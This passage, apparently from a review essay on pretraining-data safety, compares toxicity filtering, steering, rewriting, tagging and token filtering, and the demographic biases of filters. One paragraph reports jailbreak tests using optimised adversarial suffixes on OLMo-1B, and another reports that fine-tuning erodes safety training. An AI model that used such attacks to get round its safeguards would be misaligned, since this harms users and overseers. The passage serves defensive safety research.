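Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the problem of shrinking data by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 in every mixture and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, so that these made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the total. They trained OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, twice on each mixture, with different random seeds.

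Their hypothesis came from how networks store concepts. A model has far more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*.

A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medicine, for example, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's medical writing. The researchers first tested this on a tiny network that had to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added more examples of the rare patterns.

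Researchers looked for the same effect in OLMo-1B using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads (the components that combine information from different words) to separate toxic from harmless statements. Adding 25 per cent 4chan data raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point. It also increased the number of heads that separated the two very well, which matters more because steering uses those heads.

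The researchers steered the model by changing its activity as it generated text. They picked the 30 heads with the best probes and pushed their activity away from the toxic direction with weak, medium or strong force. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then used Perspective to score the output on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and ToxiGen, whose prompts concern 13 demographic groups.

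Toxicity with steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data. The table compares that mixture with C4 alone. Each cell gives the ToxiGen score, the RealToxicityPrompts score (both from 0 to 100) and the model's loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for all three.

| Method | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
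| Prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Example answers | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |

Without intervention, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With any of the interventions, it was less toxic than the C4 model given the same treatment, though fine-tuning on example answers made little difference.

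The best scores, 2.6 and 7.1, are less impressive than they look because strong steering also raised that model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, increasing its perplexity on ordinary text by about 84 per cent. A fairer comparison is between models with similar losses, such as the C4 model under strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85). Of these two, the 4chan model scored much better on ToxiGen, 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, 14.3 against 13.3. Weak steering and DPO are better evidence for the method, because they brought large improvements with almost no increase in loss.

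Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. Without steering, the attack worked on 80 per cent of requests for the C4 model and 82 per cent for the 4chan model. Strong steering cut these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent, a difference of 15 requests between the models that could easily be due to chance.

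General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25 per cent, scores ranged from 31.2 with no 4chan data to 32.8 with 20 per cent 4chan data. A model this weak might not show a loss that a larger one would.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is artificial. Toxic text on the web comes from many sources and is mixed with harmless text, while a 4chan archive has one recognisable style, which may make toxicity unusually easy for a model to separate. Ten per cent is also at least twice the share that most recent audits find in English web corpora. The "clean" end of the scale contains some toxic text too, as the audits of C4 showed. Li and colleagues recommend finding the best share for each model by experiment and don't suggest copying their 10 per cent.

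### Rewriting and tagging

*Safety Pretraining* tested removal against several ways of keeping harmful pages in a changed form. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, using mostly educational web pages that they had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 for harm. After pretraining, every model got the same chat and safety training, and at that stage all of them refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which is harmless but tends to wear away safety training, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

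| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages, unedited | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the same pages | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags and a tag-avoiding search | about 8% |

Removal alone was worse than doing nothing, but keeping only pages with a score of 0 is an extreme filter. In Dolma 3, the *Safety Pretraining* classifier scored nearly 23 per cent of documents above 0, most of them as minimal or mild. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about filters that remove only the worst few per cent.

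The gains further down the table are also hard to attribute to rewriting. Refusals and moral lessons teach a model directly how to respond to harmful requests, and they might have worked as well alongside the unedited pages, a combination the sequence doesn't include.

Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, rewrote harmful pages as explanations, lectures or conversations. One published example starts from an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child, and the published excerpt mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. The original page discussed lynching but was not itself toxic, and it is hard to see how removing these facts would benefit a model trained on the rewritten text.

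Tagging keeps the harmful text but marks it. The researchers inserted a marker at random positions in unsafe passages, at 5 per cent of their length, so the model learned to expect the marker near harmful text. When the model answers a question, a search program keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and drops the half where it is most likely. Adding the markers only during later fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30 per cent, so including them in pretraining matters. However, anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the search off.

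Li and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ways of tagging each text, with a toxicity score or with a label. When prompted for non-toxic text, the models trained with these tags scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, far below the plain C4 model's 41.4. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 28.3 and 30.1, barely better than the plain model's 31.2.

In a follow-up by several of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced the rewritten and tagged text. They trained models on safe pages only for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 per cent of pretraining, and then added the other material. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four, and those given the other material after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. The tag-avoiding search worked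 best when the tags were present from the start.

The safe-only model also scored lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. It answered 6.0 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model trained with the added material from the start. The gap may mean the unsafe pages contained useful facts, though the higher-scoring model was also trained on a good deal of synthetic text. Averages over all seven ability tests differed much less, at 36.1 and 37.2 per cent.

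Other projects rewrite toxic text more directly. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) found that a capable general model can do this without special training on toxic examples. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on rewritten text produce much less toxic output, with little effect on other tasks. It also warns that strong rewriting can make a model's prose more uniform and strip out sarcasm and emotional force. Some texts, such as insults with no other content, can't be made polite without changing their meaning. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), the researchers dropped the toxic texts that GPT-4o mini would not rewrite.

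### Filtering tokens

Rathi and Radford tested whether removing training data can eliminate an ability. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping closely related knowledge of biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

To label every token, they first examined the internal features of an existing language model and selected about 600 that responded to medical text. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. Neighbouring tokens with a weaker response also got the label, so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be labelled as a whole. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus.

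Filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents. For the same loss of medical ability, it did less damage to the model's ability in biology, because a page on farming can lose one sentence about food poisoning and keep most of its text. The advantage also grew with model size. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

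The lost ability was also slow to return. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical text. To match an unfiltered model, the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as much of this text as one whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after training. This supports the premise that later training is a poor substitute for removal, at least for knowledge.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the labelling error rate made the filter much less effective. A lower cutoff can compensate by removing more medical tokens, but it also removes more harmless ones and makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

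After being trained to decline medical questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This seems to contradict the finding that models need to train on toxic text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks are different. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words it has rarely seen in training. Toxic sentences are mostly made of words that also appear in harmless ones, so the words themselves are not unfamiliar. This explanation fits a further test, in which the filtered models separated medical from other text nearly as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious diseases, where both kinds of text were unfamiliar to them.

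Token filtering may therefore work less well for toxicity than for medicine. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also suggests this. Its researchers deliberately used post-training to teach models unwanted traits and tested whether filtering tokens could prevent it. Filtering was less reliable for broad traits that showed up throughout the text.

Wang and colleagues used loss masking for almost the reverse purpose, to let a model learn about toxic text without learning to write it. They trained OLMo 1B on its last 4 billion tokens again, with the Reddit documents mentioned earlier making up about 5 per cent. The training loss was the usual one, but summed only over tokens in low-risk sentences:

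*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

The model still sees the toxic tokens as context. If an insult is followed by "please don't talk to her like that", training does not reward the model for predicting the insult, but the model has to interpret the insult to predict the reply.

The resulting model was better at recognising toxic comments than one trained normally on the same documents, and it wrote much less toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from these documents didn't improve recognition, so the improvement must have come from the toxic sentences. A variant that penalised the model for predicting toxic tokens worked as well on these measures but made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. The experiment covers only the end of pretraining, on a model that had read little toxic text until then.

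### Which results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured abusive wording in text that a base model continued freely, and found that removing toxic text from the training data reduced it. *Safety Pretraining* measured whether a finished model complied with harmful requests, and found that removing harmful text made it more compliant. Polite instructions for a scam would get a low toxicity score from Perspective but count as a failure in *Safety Pretraining*.

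Medicine and toxicity likewise differ in what the researchers removed. The experiments support removing knowledge that a model can hardly work out for itself, such as how to make a weapon. But a model learns most abusive vocabulary from harmless text anyway, and the experiments suggest that it benefits from reading some actual abuse.

The findings conflict on how toxicity filtering affects a model's general ability. Longpre and colleagues found that it made models worse at answering questions. Soldaini and colleagues found that it made a model of similar size better at HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, and that the stricter filter helped more. Li and colleagues found almost no effect. Deleting sentences keeps the useful part of a page, which may explain some of the difference, and the studies also used different tests. Nobody seems to have compared deleting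 sentences with deleting whole pages on one corpus, using the same detector and tests.

Li and colleagues would leave raw abuse in the corpus, while *Safety Pretraining* would rewrite it. Each approach did better than its own version of clean data, but the two studies used different corpora, kinds of harm and tests. Training one model on raw toxic pages and another on rewritten versions of the same pages, with identical post-training, would do more to settle the disagreement than another comparison with clean text. The models would also need to be larger than those these teams trained, which all have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

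Developers combine removal with post-training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual content out of the pretraining corpus, trained a separate copy of the model on safety data, and combined what the two copies had learned. They plan to add detectors for individual harms. Sexual content is a sensible place to start because it is much easier to detect than hate.

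## What filters miss and whose text they remove

Filters leave some toxic text in a corpus and remove some harmless text, and both mistakes affect some groups more than others. Word lists and toxicity classifiers tend to remove sentences about women more often than sentences about men, and one well-known word list removed two-fifths of the pages in African American English. Quality filters can raise the share of toxic text in a corpus.

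Outsiders often can't tell which filters a developer used. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) sorted the filtering methods described in 55 technical reports on English language models into eight types, including word lists and lists of blocked websites. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a method for removing harmful text. They also found that descriptions became vaguer over time, as developers came to rely more on post-training.

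### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They selected sentences that name a person and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The "post-colonial" origin group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

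| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions per sample | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
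| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Every word list and toxicity classifier removed the largest share from one of the two groups of women. The difference is trivial for Perspective, at four or five mentions per sample. The removal rate for Western women is at least three times the rate for Western men with both Dolma's classifier and Profanity-check, which the Pile's makers used.

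Quality filters removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women, and they changed the gender balance much more than C4's word list did. Women account for 21.5 per cent of mentions before filtering. The figures in the table imply a share of 21.2 per cent after C4's word list and 24.7 per cent after the OpenWebText quality filter.

Pornography explains part of the gap between women and men. Among Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the top five for Western women in the samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. Removal makes women rarer in the corpus, but it also weakens the link between women and pornography, and many developers would want to weaken it.

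The filters also differ in what they remove. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity-check flagged 2,155, but Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. Perspective flagged only 459, and Profanity-check also flagged 90 per cent of those. The word lists differ even more clearly. The most frequent matches for C4's list were words such as "porn" and "nude", while those for Hatebase, a list of hate terms, included "slave", "dykes" and even "married to".

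### Quality filters as safety filters

A quality filter doesn't look for harmful text, but one might expect it to remove a good deal anyway, since it favours pages that resemble respectable sources. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this by checking how many of the sentences that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged would survive a quality filter:

| Quality filter | All sentences kept | Toxic sentences kept | Change in toxic share |
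|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | × 1.06 |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | × 1.26 |

Both filters kept a larger share of toxic sentences than of sentences overall, so the toxic share rose. If 2 per cent of sentences were toxic before filtering, about 2.5 per cent would be toxic after the OpenWebText filter. For the Wikipedia filter, the paper's text gives 93.5 per cent and its table gives 90.5, but the toxic share rises with either figure.

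"Toxic" here means only that another filter flagged the sentence. The test also covers only sentences that name a person in Wikidata, which probably leaves out most pornographic spam. Luccioni and Viviano's figures suggested that a preference for Wikipedia-like text removes most pornography but leaves much of the hate vocabulary. Educational filters also seem to remove most pornography. *Fanar* (2025), a paper on an Arabic AI system, reports finding adverts and adult content in pages with low educational scores.

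Longpre and colleagues found the same problem in whole documents and in trained models. In their corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Models trained on quality-filtered text also wrote more toxic text than a model trained on unfiltered text. A model trained without the highest-quality documents did too, so a larger share of toxic text in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

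Style seems to be part of the reason. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and reran FineWeb's educational filter on them. About 7 per cent of the documents passed only after reformatting. The same weakness may well help a racist essay in tidy prose pass the filter.

### Whose pages quality filters remove

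Quality filters also keep some writers' pages more often than others'. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted their creators' self-descriptions, and ran six quality and four language filters on another page from each site. One quality filter, much like the one used for the Pile, gives higher scores to pages that resemble those linked on Reddit. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages would retain 43 per cent of game developers' pages, while removing only the bottom tenth would discard 31 per cent of home inspectors' pages.

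Subject matter explains most of this, since Reddit users link to more pages about software than about damp in buildings. But pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that compare pages with reference text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found a related pattern in American high school newspapers. A filter like GPT-3's gave higher scores to those from cities, larger schools, and areas with better-educated residents and more expensive houses.

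One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a website from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though Lucy and colleagues had already limited the collection to pages that another program judged to be English. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained many local names. Contrary to expectation, individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

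### Identity mentions in flagged text

In a larger audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. The guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm, are in the last three rows. HateBERT is a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. Each cell gives the percentage of sentences flagged.

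| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
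| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

C4's word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The other three filters showed little difference or flagged mentions of transgender people less often.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 76.8 per cent rate for C4's list therefore applies to the sentences about transgender people in that set, not to all sentences about transgender people.

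Two groups can rank differently when rates are calculated within flagged text rather than across all text. Suppose filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about nurses, 50 of them because of a word list, and 20 of 1,000 sentences about plumbers, 15 of them because of the list. The list accounts for 50 per cent of the flagged sentences about nurses and 75 per cent of those about plumbers, but it flags 5 per cent of all sentences about nurses and only 1.5 per cent of all sentences about plumbers.

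The published numbers don't quite fit the description either. If every sentence had set off at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100 per cent, but for cisgender people they add up to 77 per cent. The sizes of the flagged and unflagged sets add up to 329,869 sentences, but the paper gives a combined total of 308,308. About 21,600 sentences may be in both sets.

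A small sample probably doesn't explain the near-total flagging of Central American mentions. The paper doesn't give the group's size, but Hatebase flagged 0.2 per cent of these sentences and HateBERT 0.4 per cent, which is possible only if there are roughly 450 or more. All the regions together have 9,975 sentences.

A more likely explanation is that the sentences are unusual. Nearly all of them contain a word from a mostly sexual list, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1 per cent. They could be pornography or escort adverts that use nationality as a label, perhaps copied across many pages. The confidence intervals assume the sentences are independent, so they would be much too narrow if most of the sentences came from a few templates. Counting the websites and removing near-copies would settle this quickly. Until someone does that, the figure is not evidence that filters remove ordinary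 writing about Guatemala.

Sexual content could explain much of the result for transgender people too. Two of the guardrails agreed moderately with C4's word list (kappa of about 0.5) and only weakly with the other filters. Separating bias from content would require human readers to label random samples of mentions of each group, including unflagged ones.

### What the annotators would keep

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each sentence in a sample of 500, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of those the guardrails flagged.

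These figures don't mean that nearly nine out of ten flags are wrong. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are probably borderline more often than flagged text in general. The students could also find a sentence offensive and still want to keep it, for instance because it expressed a political view.

The two students agreed on 85 per cent of the 500 sentences and disagreed on about 75, for a kappa of 0.46. If they chose removal about equally often, each would have removed about 17 per cent of the sentences, and both would have chosen to remove about 46 of the same ones. They would then have kept about 76 per cent of the sentences if one vote were enough to remove a sentence, and about 91 per cent if removal required both votes.

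Their written reasons suggest how hard the task was. They marked an advert for "camgirls" for removal because it objectified sex workers, but kept an advert for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. A clearer case was a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier flagged even though removing it seems unlikely to benefit a model.

The guardrail results also give some idea of what the filters miss. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged as unsafe. Two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters targets. MD-Judge classified 2,948 sentences, or 1.1 per cent, as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people. Some of these are presumably real misses, but guardrails are built to classify chats, and the students would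 have kept most of what the guardrails flagged.

### C4's word list and African American English

The best-known evidence that filters remove minority writing concerns C4's word list, which its compilers made only to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the list and found that the list had removed 7.6 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the tokens.

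Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned races or ethnic groups, but many of them contained the offensive or sexual text that the blocklist was meant to remove. In a sample of 50 documents that the researchers read, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

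They also estimated each page's dialect:

| Dialect | Pages removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | – |

Working backwards gives African American English a share of about 0.11 per cent of the pages before the word list removed any. The list lowered that share, but most of the scarcity came from the crawl, the earlier filters or the dialect detector. The detector was trained on tweets and US census data, and it may not recognise African American writers who use standard English on their websites. The word list also includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, so the same word can cause a page to be classified as African American English and then deleted.

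Few developers today would delete a page for a single word, so the 42 per cent is mainly of historical interest, but the problem with dialect remains. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others, and the classifier flagged more of the former at every cutoff between the extremes. Some of the difference could be real, because Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless and had nobody read them.

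### How identity words become signals of toxicity

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces these errors to the labelled comments that classifiers learn from. A lot of abuse targets minorities, so the names of minority groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. Annotators who don't know African American English also tend to mistake it for abuse. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026).

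A classifier can learn to associate an identity term with toxicity from how often the term appears in toxic comments. Suppose it learns from 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic, and "gay" appears in 60 of the toxic comments and 40 of the others. The word is then 13.5 times as common in toxic comments (6 per cent against 0.44 per cent). A simple classifier that treats words as independent will multiply the odds of toxicity by 13.5 whenever it finds the word, so a web page that would otherwise score 0.02 gets 0.22. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the page, but one with the cutoff of 0.2 that some researchers have used for training data would remove it.

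Real classifiers use more context, but the effect remains. When Ghimire ran toxic-bert on a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman, the sentence scored 0.68. Changing "Christian" to "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90. Since only one word changed, neither dialect nor subject can explain the difference.

Reclaimed slurs are especially hard for classifiers. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test of four detectors on harmless sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The detectors got only 18 to 40 per cent of these sentences right, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues then tested five open systems, including two current guardrails, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones that look similar.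 More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. In such languages, filters may remove harmless text and still leave abuse in.

Deleting flagged text changes the associations in what remains. Suppose 1,000 sentences in a corpus contain "gay", of which 50 are abusive, 300 are about marriage or dating, and 650 are about other things. A filter deletes 40 of the abusive sentences, 150 of those about marriage or dating, and 10 of the others. In the remaining 800, the abusive share falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, as the developer intended. But the share about marriage or dating also falls, from 30 to 19 per cent, so a model trained on this text would learn a weaker link between gay people and marriage.

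*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that strictly filtering C4 with Perspective made the trained models worse at predicting every kind of text tested. Predictions worsened more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned tweets, and more for sentences about actresses than for sentences about male actors. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well.

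### The size of the losses

Most of the filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested for harmful content removed less than 1 per cent of the mentions of any group. Dolma's classifier removes mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men, but by the figures in their table it lowers women's overall share of mentions by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Such losses are arguably too small to matter, and the choice of quality filter has a far larger effect.

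I think this reply is right for well-known people and a cautious classifier, but it covers less than it seems to because the benchmark counts only people with a Wikidata entry. It excludes sentences about "lesbians" or "Muslims" in general unless they also name someone. It also doesn't account for the writer's dialect, so it wouldn't detect the 42 per cent loss for African American English.

The low rates also depend on high cutoffs and on deleting single sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a cutoff of 0.8 for Perspective. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of C4's documents. Losses grow if a developer deletes a whole page for one flagged sentence.

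A developer can check most of this before training by running the filter on a sample and counting what it removes for each group and dialect. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing such counts with every word list. Counting would take very little computation compared with training a model, and it would show whether the losses in a given corpus are closer to 1 per cent or 42 per cent.

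## Rebalancing stereotyped associations

Deleting toxic pages usually has little effect on a stereotyped association, because it removes similar shares of the sentences on both sides of the comparison. In the invented corpus used earlier to explain PMI, 300 sentences pair "nurse" with "she" and 50 pair it with "he". If a filter removes 4 per cent of each group, 288 and 48 remain, and the ratio is still six to one.

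An editor who wants equal counts has to delete 250 of the 300 sentences that pair "nurse" with "she" (83 per cent) or add 250 that pair it with "he". "Nurse" would still appear at 1.5 times the rate in sentences with "she", because the corpus has only 100,000 of those and 150,000 with "he". Making the two rates equal takes about 400 added "he" sentences or 267 deleted "she" sentences.

A filter changes the ratio more if it removes the two groups unevenly. Removing a share *a* of the "she" sentences and *b* of the "he" sentences multiplies the ratio by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). If the filter removes 4 per cent of the 350 nurse sentences, and all 14 of those contain "she", the ratio only falls from 6 to 5.7. For a large change, the filter must remove a much larger share of these sentences than of the rest of the corpus, and mostly from one group. That could happen with "nurse", because nurses are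 stock characters in pornography. A filter that removed 100 of the "she" sentences and 2 of the "he" sentences would lower the ratio to about 4.2.

Trhlik and colleagues found evidence of uneven removal. They pretrained small BERT-like models on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which 3.39 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the models' bias significantly, while removing the same number of harmless sentences didn't reduce it nearly as much. The bias score combines two general stereotype tests, and abusive text states many of the stereotypes in such tests outright. The result doesn't show whether less explicit associations, such as the one between nurses and women, also changed.

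### Thinning out negative sentences

Regard balancing deletes sentences that portray a group negatively until they make up no more than a fixed share of the sentences about that group. Udagawa and colleagues labelled each sentence in their Common Crawl sample for regard, then applied this method with a limit of 1 per cent for every group.

For some groups this is a large cut. If 200 sentences in 1,000 are negative, roughly the share for white people, the limit allows only 8 of them, so 96 per cent must be removed.

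The researchers then checked how often particular words appeared in the remaining sentences about each group. The probability of "supremacist" appearing in a sentence about white people fell to 19 per cent of its former value, and that of "racists" to 18 per cent. For Arabs, "terrorist" fell to 46 per cent and "assaults" to 26 per cent, while "generosity" and "hospitality" rose to as much as 112 per cent. This rise would be expected if the cap removed about a tenth of all sentences about Arabs but few of those containing these two words.

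By the same arithmetic, over a third of the sentences that paired "arab" with "terrorist" were not negative, which would explain why that link fell less than the others. Some of these sentences may object to the stereotype, and the method is meant to keep such sentences.

The test is also somewhat circular. The researchers picked these words because they often appeared in negative sentences, so deleting negative sentences was bound to make the words rarer. Nobody has trained a model on the edited corpus, so its effect on model behaviour is unknown.

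### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every sentence but multiplies its contribution to the training loss by a weight. In the nurse example, a developer could give each "she" sentence a weight of 0.58 and each "he" sentence a weight of 3.5. Each group would then have a total weight of 175, and the 350 sentences together would count for as much as before. Sampling some sentences more often than others has much the same effect.

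Reweighting doesn't delete or falsify any text, but it makes 50 sentences count as much as 175. If 20 of them come from one television series about a male nurse, that series counts three and a half times as much in training. Each sentence also contributes to many associations, so a weight that corrects the link between nursing and women may worsen another, such as the link between nursing and Filipinos.

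George, Chew and Needell, in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, adjust word counts instead of sentences. They wanted to deal with links between two words that share a stereotype although neither refers to gender. Suppose a corpus refers to engineers as men twice as often as it refers to them as women, and calls male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. "Engineer" and "handsome" will then occur together more than they would in a corpus with equal numbers of male and female engineers. The corrected probability, as a fraction of the original, is

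(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7.

So the link between the two words should be a seventh weaker.

The general method imagines a word *b*′ that means the same as *b* but has no association with gender, and estimates how often it would occur with another word *a*:

*P*(*a*, *b*′) ≈ Σₓ *P*(*a* | *b*, *s* = *x*) *P*(*s* = *x*) *P*(*b*).

Here *s* records whether the surrounding words lean masculine, feminine or neither. The formula keeps the association between *a* and *b* in each setting, but replaces how often *b* appears in each setting with how often that setting occurs in the whole corpus. Word embeddings built from the corrected counts scored lower on tests of bias and lost a little semantic quality. The method reduced only some of the indirect stereotypes tested. It also needs a table of word counts, which some embedding methods use directly but language models don't.

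### Swapping the groups

Counterfactual augmentation copies sentences and swaps the group mentioned in each copy, so "She is a nurse" is copied as "He is a nurse". Copying all 350 nurse sentences this way gives 350 with "he" and 350 with "she". The method needs no list of stereotypes, because adding swapped copies throughout a corpus equalises every word's link with the two pronouns. This includes words such as "pregnant", whose skew towards "she" nobody wants to remove.

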